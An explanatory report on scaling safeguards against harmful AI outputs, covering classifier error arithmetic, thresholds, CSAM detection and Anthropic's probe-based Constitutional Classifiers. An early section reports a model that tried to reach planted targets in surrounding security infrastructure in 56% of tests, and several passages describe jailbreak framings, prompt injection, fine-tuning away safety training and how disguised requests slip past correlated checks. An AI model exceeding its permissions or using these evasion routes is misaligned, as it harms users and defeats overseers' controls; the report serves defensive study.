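# Scalable mitigations for harmful AI outputs: what scaling means and how mitigations are evaluated across deployments

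## What is a mitigation, and what does it mean for one to scale?

In AI safety, a mitigation is a measure that makes an AI system less likely to produce a harmful output, or that limits the damage when it does. Companies often use "safeguard" to mean the same thing. The systems are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and write a reply to whatever a person types. Some can also run code or browse the web. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A mitigation is scalable if it keeps working when that many people use the system. A measure can do well on a thousand test questions and still be nearly worthless at that scale because it costs too much, only works in English, or can be bypassed with a method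 someone posts on a forum.

"Mitigation" is a broad term. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) defines it as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk" and collects 831 examples from 13 policy and research documents. It sorts them into governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. Much of this concerns how an organisation runs itself, and many of the examples were listed without the risk they address.

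The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, has a more technical list. Developers can limit a model's capabilities, for instance by removing weapons-related text from its training data. They can train it to respond safely, run automated checks on its inputs and outputs, and control who gets access to what. They can also help outsiders, such as governments, defend themselves. The Forum wrote the list only for very severe harms: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. Many of the same methods are also used for scams and conversations about suicide, though success is defined differently there.

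### What counts as a harmful output

The familiar case is deliberate misuse, in which someone wants text for a scam, code for an attack or instructions for a weapon, and the output is harmful because of what that person will do with it. Often you can't tell from the text alone whether an output is harmful. An explanation of how a virus infects cells is equally useful to a vaccine researcher and to someone who wants to infect people. People in the field call such information "dual-use".

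Harm to a vulnerable user differs from misuse because nobody is attacking anything. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A model that responds with cheerful curiosity may reinforce the belief. A flat refusal to talk would also be a poor result, because it may leave the person worse off, so the aim, unlike with misuse, is a better answer. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, partly so that Claude would not simply refuse to engage with people in distress (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025).

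The model itself can also misbehave. A user asks for something ordinary, and the system does something nobody authorised while carrying out the request. "Output" here therefore has to include commands and actions as well as prose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as a route to severe cyber harm separate from malicious users. To test for it, the company gave models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment and planted tempting targets in the security infrastructure around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

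Bengio and colleagues also include systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. This report does not cover those risks because no check on an individual reply could catch them.

### One request, several layers

Suppose a person asks a chatbot for working code that breaks into a certain kind of server.

An access tier is the company's decision, made before any message arrives, about what an account may use. In its description of safeguards for more dangerous models, Anthropic explains that it would manually vet some users, checking whether their organisation is legitimate and how well it protects information, and then give them models without certain output restrictions. A tier can also add restrictions, as when OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

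The next step is a check on the input, usually by a classifier, a model that scores the request as harmful or harmless. The classifier may be a language model following written instructions, a smaller model trained for this one job, or something simpler. A good input check also covers files and web pages that the system reads along the way, because an attacker can plant instructions there for the model to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

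If the request gets through, the model's own training is the next layer. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then have people or other models rate its attempts, and adjust it towards the answers that score well. The model may learn to refuse outright or to give a safer answer, which in this case could mean explaining the type of flaw and how to patch it while leaving out the working attack. A second classifier can score the reply as the model writes it and cut it off partway.

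When a request is flagged, Anthropic can continue the conversation by adding instructions behind the scenes that steer the reply, or by using fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. On Claude Fable 5, for example, flagged requests about offensive hacking go to an older model (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*). Rerouting can also be used to help people in distress. OpenAI (2025) at first sent the parts of conversations that show acute distress to reasoning models. It then switched to GPT-5 Instant for users who had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, to give them a helpful answer sooner.

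Another layer of mitigation applies to the account. Repeated attempts to get attack code may bring a warning or a ban, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions closing the same person's other accounts and hearing appeals. Finally, developers can review logs later to find abuse that isn't visible in any single message. For example, ten thousand requests for political comments from linked accounts may be an influence campaign, even though each request looks harmless by itself. Anthropic looks for such abuse by having a model summarise individual interactions and then analysing the summaries together.

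Developers use several layers because each one misses some harmful requests, and they hope that different layers miss different ones. If two checks each missed 10% of harmful requests, and missed them independently, only 1% would get past both. Independence is a big assumption, though. Anthropic builds its classifiers out of Claude models, so a disguised request that gets past the model answering it could plausibly get past the model checking it too. For this reason the Frontier Model Forum describes testing layers together as well as one at a time.

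### How to describe a check that makes mistakes

Every check misses some harmful messages and flags some harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful, so the prevalence of harm (how often it occurs in the traffic) is 1%. A classifier flags 8 of the 10, so its recall (the share of harmful messages it catches) is 80%. It also flags 20 of the 990 harmless messages, a false positive rate of about 2%. In total it flags 28 of the 1,000 messages, a flag rate of 2.8%. Only 8 of those 28 are harmful, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is about 29%.

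Most of the classifier's flags are wrong, even though it seems fairly accurate, because harmful messages are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Real prevalence can be far below 1%. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking.

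A developer can raise recall by flagging messages at a lower score, but this also flags more harmless messages. Whatever the classifier's design, someone has to decide how many blocked medical questions are acceptable for each attacker caught.

These figures also depend on who is sending the messages. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a system's safeguards, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction or splitting it into steps that look innocent. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, so it is much more useful to an attacker than a method that works once. Developers try to find such weaknesses before attackers do through red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to make the system fail. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output.

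Ordinary users can also cause failures unintentionally, through distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a mitigation was built or tested on and the cases it is later used on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in very long ones, where a model that first pointed someone to a crisis line might eventually give an answer it shouldn't. If developers train and test mostly on short conversations, a conversation of hundreds of messages is a distribution shift.

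### Six things "scalable" can mean

When someone calls a mitigation scalable, it is worth asking in what respect, because at least six different demands hide in the word.

Most obviously, a mitigation has to scale with volume. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). People can't review every message at that volume, however good they are at it. Automated classifiers can keep up, and they leave people a manageable number of cases to review. At OpenAI, for example, trained staff assess the conversations and accounts that automated systems have flagged.

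Cost per message is a separate matter. A company could in principle buy enough computers to have a large language model judge every message, but the bill would grow with every new user and everyone would wait longer for a reply. A linear probe avoids most of this cost and delay. It is a very small classifier that reads the activations of the model it guards, the intermediate numbers the model already computes while producing its answer, so it adds little computation. Expensive checks are still sometimes worthwhile. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools for signs of misbehaviour by the model, "with significant compute cost".

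A keyword list costs even less to run and can handle any volume, but it copes badly with a variety of users and languages. It flags crime novelists and misses threats written in slang or in a language the list doesn't include. A classifier trained on many languages is more likely to get these cases right because it can respond to meaning and context, although it will probably do worse in languages it saw little of. Variety also causes problems for very simple measures, such as giving users a crisis number. The American number, 988, is no use to someone in Kenya. OpenAI therefore had ChatGPT give 988 in the United States, the Samaritans in Britain and an international directory of helplines elsewhere, which covers far more people with one rule.

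Developers also keep replacing their models. A linear probe generally needs retraining for every new version because the activations it reads have changed, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that this can be quick. Anthropic detects known images of child sexual abuse by computing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image and looking for a match in a database. This process doesn't involve the language model, so it doesn't need to change when the model is replaced.

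The demand that outsiders notice least, I suspect most developers would agree, is the number of products.

Many people use ChatGPT and Claude through other companies' software, which connects to the model through a programming interface (an API). Banning an abusive user works well in a company's own app, but through an API the company may see only the developer's account, with thousands of people behind it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to consider giving each user an ID that makes misuse traceable. Similarly, fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers have to set it up themselves. Trained refusals avoid this gap because they are part of the model. But if a model's developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can train it further, and the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough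 to undo the safety training.

Finally, attackers learn. Blocking the exact wording of a known jailbreak works only until someone rewords it, which may take minutes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found that prompt injection still succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries, even though developers' reported figures had been improving. An ongoing routine for finding and fixing vulnerabilities holds up better. Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and has contractors watch forums and black markets for new ones. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models and adds fresh automated attacks. This work has to continue because the protection weakens if it stops.

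A property that helps a mitigation meet one of the six demands often makes it worse at meeting another. A probe needs little compute because it reuses the model's internal computations, but this also ties it to one version of the model. A trained refusal applies in every product built on the model because it is part of the model, but repairing it properly therefore requires more training, while attackers can share a new trick in an afternoon. Human reviewers can weigh context that a classifier misses, but doing so takes time.

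## What do small error rates amount to across a very large user base?

The earlier example had 10 harmful messages in 1,000, but a formula gives the precision for any prevalence and any classifier.

Call the prevalence p, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N messages, pN are harmful, and the classifier flags a share r of them, which makes prN correct flags. The other (1 − p)N messages are harmless, and the classifier flags a share f of those, which adds (1 − p)fN false flags. When the correct flags are divided by all the flags, N cancels, which leaves:

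precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Because N cancels, a service doesn't lose precision just by growing. What grows is the number of people affected by the errors.

Suppose a hypothetical service handles 100 million messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would both look good in a test report. Of the 10,000 harmful messages a day, the classifier catches 9,500 and misses 500. It also flags about 100,000 harmless messages, so its precision is only about 9%, meaning about 10 in 11 flags are wrong.

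The same classifier would seem nearly flawless on a test set in which half the messages were harmful, because its precision there would be 99.9%. Developers have good reason to fill test sets with harmful examples, since if only 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read millions of ordinary messages to find a few hundred harmful ones. But precision on such a set is a very poor measure of precision in use. OpenAI (2026) gave the subject its own section in the model card (a public account of how a developer built and tested a model) for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) singles out that explanation as something safety teams need. ROOST makes free moderation software and helped launch the image classifier, so it has an interest in the tool, but the arithmetic supports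 its view on this point.

If the developer halves the false positive rate to 0.05% and nothing else changes, false flags fall to about 50,000 a day and precision rises to about 16%. If prevalence doubles instead, precision also rises to about 16%, but 1,000 harmful messages get through every day instead of 500. A rise in precision can therefore mean either that the classifier got better or that harmful messages became more common. If a new warning instead persuades half the abusers to stop, precision drops to about 4.5%, even though the classifier is just as good and the service is safer.

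Improving recall to catch all 10,000 harmful messages would barely change the classifier's precision, which would still be about 9%. When harm is rare, precision depends mainly on how f compares with pr. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to about equal pr, which here means wrongly flagging only about 1 in 10,500 harmless messages.

Developers don't know p exactly and often estimate it with an automated grader that makes its own mistakes, but they can count the flag rate directly. On the invented service, the flag rate is 0.11%, barely above the false positive rate, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. A measured flag rate, such as those Anthropic has reported for its Constitutional Classifiers, is therefore a useful rough upper bound on the false positive rate.

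### How false flags build up for one person

If the false positive rate is the lower one, 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages, perhaps over a month or two of regular use, has about a 39% chance of getting at least one false flag. The chance of getting none is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%.

Heavy users are more likely to be falsely flagged. A user who sends 10,000 harmless messages has about an 88% chance of being flagged at least three times. A company that closed accounts after three flags, and never let old flags expire, would eventually ban most of its heaviest users even if they had done nothing wrong.

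These figures assume that errors are independent from one message to the next. In practice, a classifier responds to a message's content, so it usually makes the same mistake on the same kind of message. Because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly, the errors are likely to recur for the same users. A biologist may want to know how to grow a dangerous bacterium, a nurse how much of a painkiller is fatal, and a company's security staff how a piece of attack code works. They all have ordinary professional reasons to ask, but their questions contain words the classifier is meant to detect. These examples are inferred from how classifiers work, and the size of the effect will differ between classifiers.

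An average can also hide large differences between users. Suppose, in another invented case, that 1% of users work in such fields and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of their messages, while the rate for everyone else is about 0.01%. If all users send equally many messages, the average is still 0.05%. After 1,000 harmless messages each, only about 1 user in 10 has had any false flag, far fewer than the 39% expected if errors were independent. But the specialists have had about 40 each, and together they receive 80% of all false flags.

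The service therefore works better for most people than the simple calculation suggests, but it is nearly unusable for a few. Repeated flags are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier may be repeating the same mistake, as it might when it flags a nurse's questions about overdoses three times.

Missed harms also cluster. If a classifier with 95% recall made independent errors, an attacker who sent 20 harmful requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. But an attacker who has found a wording the classifier misses can keep using it, so the 95% recall no longer predicts that attacker's chances.

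### Messages, conversations and people

Developers publish rates per message, per conversation (or "session") and per user. Readers can't rank developers by comparing rates in different units, because the conversion between them depends on how people behave.

Suppose the invented service has 10 million users a day, and each sends ten messages, split evenly over two conversations. As before, 10,000 of the 100 million messages are harmful, a rate of 0.01% per message. If each harmful message comes from a different person, 0.1% of users and 0.05% of conversations involve harm. If 1,000 people instead send all the harmful messages, ten each, both figures are 0.01%, while the rate per message stays the same. Converting OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking into a number of people therefore requires knowing how many such messages each person sends.

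Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per message, per conversation or per person. If one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation and errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.05% per message becomes about 2% for a conversation of 40 messages. A developer who reports 2% may therefore have the same classifier as one who reports 0.05%. Recall usually looks better per person for the same reason. If errors are independent, a classifier that catches half of harmful messages will flag seven out of eight people who send three of them.

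The share of users who get a false flag also depends on the period measured, and is much smaller over a day than over a year.

Counts of official reports are also hard to interpret. American companies report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In its child-safety figures for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or image, and that one report may include many images. It also sends supplementary reports when it has more information about the worst cases. The number of reports therefore doesn't equal the number of offenders or images. It also doesn't measure how much abuse takes place. ROOST points out that reports may go up simply because more companies get good detection tools.

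### Where to set the threshold

The threshold is the score above which a classifier flags a message. The table shows four possible thresholds for one classifier on the invented service, with 10,000 harmful messages a day. All the figures are made up.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful messages missed per day | Harmless messages flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
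| Very high | 50% | 0.001% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 10,000 | 44% |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 500 | 100,000 | 9% |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The last few percentage points of recall add by far the most false flags per extra harmful message caught. Moving from the very high row to the high row catches 3,000 more harmful messages and adds 9,000 false flags, or three per extra catch. Moving from high to medium adds 60 per extra catch, and moving from medium to low adds 2,250.

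Whether 60 is too many depends on the harm. Making 60 people rephrase a chemistry question may be justified if it stops one person who is trying to make a nerve agent, but inconveniencing that many people would not be justified to stop one insulting poem. This is a good reason to set separate thresholds for different kinds of harm.

If the scores are calibrated, meaning that a message scored 0.3 has a 30% chance of being harmful, a simple rule determines when to act. Let D be the damage prevented by acting on a harmful message, and C the damage done by taking the same action on a harmless one. Acting on a message with score s is worthwhile when sD > (1 − s)C, or equivalently when s > C / (C + D). If a miss is 60 times as bad as a false flag, the developer should act on any score above about 1.6%. If a false flag is 19 times as bad as a miss, the score has to exceed 95%.

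Kivlichan's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* lists calibration among the improvements in a moderation model that OpenAI released in 2024 and lets developers use for free. But calibration depends on how common harm is. Scores that match the true probabilities on one service will be too high on another where harm is rarer, so a developer who copies a threshold from elsewhere may get many more false flags than expected.

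The harder problem is that nobody can measure C and D on one scale. They also fall on different people, since a biologist who loses an afternoon to refusals loses it to protect someone else. A developer who is unsure where to set the threshold can start low and accept the extra false flags as a safety margin, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

### Matching the response to the error rate

The harm from a false flag depends mostly on how the developer responds to it. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use its moderation models, suggests filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer or taking action against accounts that submit flagged material. These responses need very different levels of certainty.

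The effect on the 100,000 harmless messages that the invented service flags every day at the medium threshold depends on how the company responds. If it only logs them, the senders notice nothing, though a reviewer may see their messages. A precision of 9% is tolerable for logging, but logging prevents nothing unless someone later acts on the log. A warning is a small annoyance for most people, but hurtful to a user who was describing something that had happened to them. Fallback gives the user a somewhat worse answer, though perhaps no worse on an easy question.

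Blocking is worse, since the nurse gets no answer. Suspension also cuts the person off from everything else they were using the service for. At 9% precision, a rule that automatically suspended the sender of every flagged message would lock out up to 100,000 innocent people a day.

A report to the police can lead to a search or an arrest, so the company needs to be nearly certain before making one. Suppose it wanted 99% of automatic reports to be correct and accepted a recall of only 50%. With 1 in 10,000 messages harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 2 million harmless messages, and even that would produce about 50 false reports a day. This accuracy would also be hard to prove, because a developer would have to run the classifier on about 6 million harmless messages without any false flags to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low.

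Companies therefore have people review flagged material before reporting it. OpenAI uses a database of known abuse images and an outside classifier to detect material. Its child-safety team then reviews the detected material and reports confirmed cases to NCMEC, which reviews the reports before sending them to law enforcement. ROOST explains that an organisation seeking access to OpenAI's image classifier must show that it can both review flagged images and report them.

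Review only works if there are enough reviewers. At the medium threshold, the invented service has nearly 110,000 flags a day. At two minutes each, reviewing a day's flags would take about 3,650 hours, or around 456 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. At the high threshold, 75 people would be enough, but the classifier would miss 2,000 harmful messages instead of 500. A company can limit the review work and still respond to more of the harmful messages by using several thresholds on the same score, so that a moderate score leads to a log entry or a fallback and only the highest scores go to a person.

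It can also make the response harsher when the behaviour continues. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find or create sexual material involving children. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT explains the consequences, points the person towards specialist help, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

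Starting with a one-day pause limits the harm a single mistake can do. But the later steps depend on repeated flags, which are good evidence only if the errors are fairly independent. A social worker who keeps asking about grooming, or a survivor who keeps returning to their own abuse, could in principle be flagged several times because of the same recurring error. Counting flags would not reveal this, but a person who looks at the whole history might notice it.

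### OpenAI's image classifier of November 2026

OpenAI announced an image classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026. Fingerprint matching can't find new abuse images, so the classifier estimates from the image itself whether it shows abuse. It also gives a separate signal for whether AI may have generated the image. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier.

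OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. These figures are consistent, because getting the same number of correct flags from 48% fewer flags multiplies precision, the share of flags that are correct, by about 1.9. For example, if 200 of the old tool's 1,000 flags were correct (20%), 200 of the new classifier's 520 flags would be correct (about 38%).

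The figures also imply that at least about 48% of the old tool's flags on this set of images were wrong. If more than about 52% had been correct, the new classifier would have had to find more abusive images than it flagged. In the example with 200 correct flags, false flags fall by 60%, from 800 to 320. This is a large gain for reviewers, since each false flag takes time and each true one exposes them to a disturbing image.

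The 48% doesn't give the recall of either tool. The comparison would come out the same whether both found nearly all the abusive images or both missed a third of them. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, attributes the result to "early internal evaluations", while The Indian Express (2026) attributes it to early testing with partners. Kumari's account is more likely, because Newsroom America gives the 48% as OpenAI's own estimate and lists the partners' results separately. The figure is an early result from the company that built the tool, on its own traffic, and other services may see a smaller or larger improvement.

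The partners' results suggest that the classifier is useful elsewhere, but they measure different things and can't be compared directly. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a kind of precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one type of image.

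Recall also varied with who was in the picture. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports from the model card that the main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as showing Black people, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups (10% to 16%). If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed. Results were also weaker for the youngest children.

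OpenAI could catch more of these images by lowering the threshold for everyone, but reviewers would get more false flags and the 48% saving would shrink. Better training data might close the gap without adding false flags. OpenAI depends on other organisations for such data, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues treat the gap as a problem for the whole field. One of them works at ROOST, and they praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other makers of such classifiers haven't published model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools do any better.

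## How can every message be checked at an affordable cost?

The example of the invented service left out the cost of running its classifier. The most capable classifiers are language models, which have to process a whole conversation before they can judge it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. A company that wants to check every message needs either a cheap classifier that is good enough or a way to use the expensive one only on the few messages that need it.

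Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers now use both. The company has published costs for several versions, so readers can see how much each change saved.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks that extract information from a model about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules naming harmful and harmless categories. In their chemical-weapons version, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. The harmless categories are meant to limit false flags, since a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry might learn to flag all chemistry.

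Sharma and colleagues then used a "helpful-only" language model to write the training examples, first requests in every category and then replies to them. Such a model lacks the training that makes a model refuse, so it can supply examples of harmful replies. They used another model to filter out any remaining refusals. To get more variety, they translated and reworded the examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless material from contractors.

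Synthetic examples let developers train the classifier even though real requests for help with a nerve agent are very rare. They also make the classifier easier to update. If a new danger appears, developers can add a category, generate examples and retrain.

The 2025 system had an input classifier that read the request and an output classifier that scored the reply while the model was writing it. After every token, the output classifier estimated from the text so far how likely the whole reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply. Users expect an answer to appear as the model writes it, so this check can't wait for the end, and the system can't take back words it has already shown. The check also depends on reliable software. During testing, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

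Sharma and colleagues' first prototype classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made them useless as a product. The team then greatly expanded the harmless categories, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The improved system needed 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

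That second figure amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The figure also applies only to the chemical-weapons rules. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the rules for all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. Refusals also rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

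### Reading the reply together with the request

The reply "about 30 grams" could refer to flour or to a poison, and the 2025 output classifier could not distinguish them because it received only the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which processes the request first and then checks the reply together with the request as the model writes it.

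Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in this system about half as often per attempt. But it cost 50% more to run, because a model the size of Haiku now read the replies instead of a smaller one.

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive check. Call the cost of the cheap check c1, the cost of the expensive check c2, and the share of traffic that the cheap check passes on (the escalation rate) e. The average cost per exchange is:

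cost = c1 + e·c2

The paper's cheap check cost about a third as much as its expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the expensive check costs 1 unit per message, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units, which is 43% of the cost of running the expensive check on everything. The cheap check accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, the same share the paper reports.

The cheap check accounts for most of the total cost because it runs on every exchange. Halving its cost would reduce the total from 0.43 to 0.27, while halving the cost of the expensive check would reduce it only to 0.38.

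A cheap check can also be allowed many more false alarms than a classifier that refuses requests by itself. Users wouldn't accept a chatbot that refused 10% of all messages, but most won't notice if the system takes a second look at 10% of them.

### Linear probes

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the check further by using a linear probe, which reuses the guarded model's activations. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

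At each token t, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score zₜ. A standard function converts the score into a probability, so a score of zero becomes 50%. The probe works best when it uses activations from all the model's layers, the successive stages in which the model processes text.

A probe that scores thousands of tokens will sometimes produce a high score for no good reason, and one high score is enough to stop a reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

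z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +12, the average is −3, so the single spike has little effect. Actually harmful content should score high for many tokens and pull the average up. Once the probe is in use, a running average replaces the 16-token window. It blends each new score into one stored number, so the system doesn't have to keep the last 16 scores.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is also difficult because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give weapons instructions. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless in the harmful exchange and as harmful in the other, so the probe would end up giving it about a 50% probability of being harmful.

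Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving some tokens more weight than others in the training penalty, or loss:

loss = Σ wₜ·ℓₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here ℓₜ is the penalty at token t, which grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. The weights wₜ add up to 1, and τ determines how strongly they favour high scores. The researchers set τ to 1.

For example, suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −1 and 4. Their weights are about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. Almost all the training signal comes from the point where the probe detects harm, and the probe is barely penalized for treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless and the score of 4 is a mistake, the same weighting puts nearly the whole penalty on that mistake. This suits how the probe will be used, since a single confident false flag can spoil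 an otherwise good answer. In tests, smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a further explanation for why probes work. It compares the activations to Claude's "gut intuitions" and argues that an attacker will find them harder to manipulate than the text. There is some reason to be cautious about how much special information activations contain. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model reading an altered copy of the exchange, such as one with different formatting.

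Monitors did better with the original activations in every setting, but only slightly. They were compared by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The advantage over the best alternative was at most 0.014, and most scores were above 0.95. These monitors were more complex than linear probes, and none looked for weapons information. Still, the result suggests that a good reader could recover from the text much of what a probe finds. The stronger argument for probes is that they need little extra compute, while rereading the text takes another full run of a model.

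### The production system and its refusal rate

In the final version, the probe screens everything, and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads only what the probe escalates. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a biologist's question a score of +1 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.8. With a threshold of zero, the biologist would get an answer even though the probe's score suggested harm.

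The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Because its own cost is close to zero, the cost formula reduces to 0.055 × c2, about an eighth of the 0.43 × c2 that the earlier cascade needed. Cunningham and colleagues also report an eightfold saving. Their full comparison sets the compute of the separate input and output classifiers at 100:

| System | Relative compute | Refusal rate on production traffic |
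|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. The researchers also moved to newer models and improved the software, and they attribute a threefold saving to the updated expensive classifier alone.

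Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute when it guards Claude Opus 4.0. That percentage depends on the guarded model as well as the classifier, so the same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that takes less compute to run.

A nearly free first check also makes the total cost more sensitive to the escalation rate. If a news story prompted many people to ask about nerve agents and escalations doubled, the cost of the probe system would double too. The cost of the earlier cascade would rise by only 23%, because most of its spending goes on the first check. The probe system would still be much cheaper in absolute terms.

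The final system costs the least to run of the four, but it doesn't have the lowest refusal rate. At 100 million messages a day, its 0.050% rate would mean 50,000 refusals, compared with 36,000 for the earlier cascade. This may be because the probe now supplies slightly more than half of the final score and, when tested by itself, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The measurements also differ, since the 0.050% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which Anthropic recorded the system's verdicts without acting on them, while the other rates come from the first week after each system went live. The systems also guarded different models at different times, so different traffic may explain part of the gap of 0.014 percentage points.

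Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. But the 0.38 was a rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, under rules for chemical weapons only. The table's 0.073% is the refusal rate of a later implementation of the original design on live traffic, with rules for all four kinds of weapon. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about four refusals, far too few for a reliable measurement. The drop from 0.073% to the final design's 0.050% is about 32%, which is a fairer comparison but still an imperfect one.

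### When a second layer helps

Multiplying two layers' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. They usually aren't, because some requests are harder than others for any classifier.

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests go through two checks, either of which can block them. Of these, 900 are plainly worded, and each check misses 2% of them. The other 100 are well disguised, and each check misses 82% of them. Each check misses 100 requests in total (18 plain and 82 disguised), or 10%. If the checks' errors were independent across all requests, 10 requests would get past both. If the errors are independent only within each group, about 68 get past both, nearly all of them disguised.

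Within each group, the errors in this example are independent. The second check adds so little only because the same requests are hard for both checks. An attacker who sends only disguised requests will get past both about two-thirds of the time, so adding a third check of the same kind would be a poor use of money.

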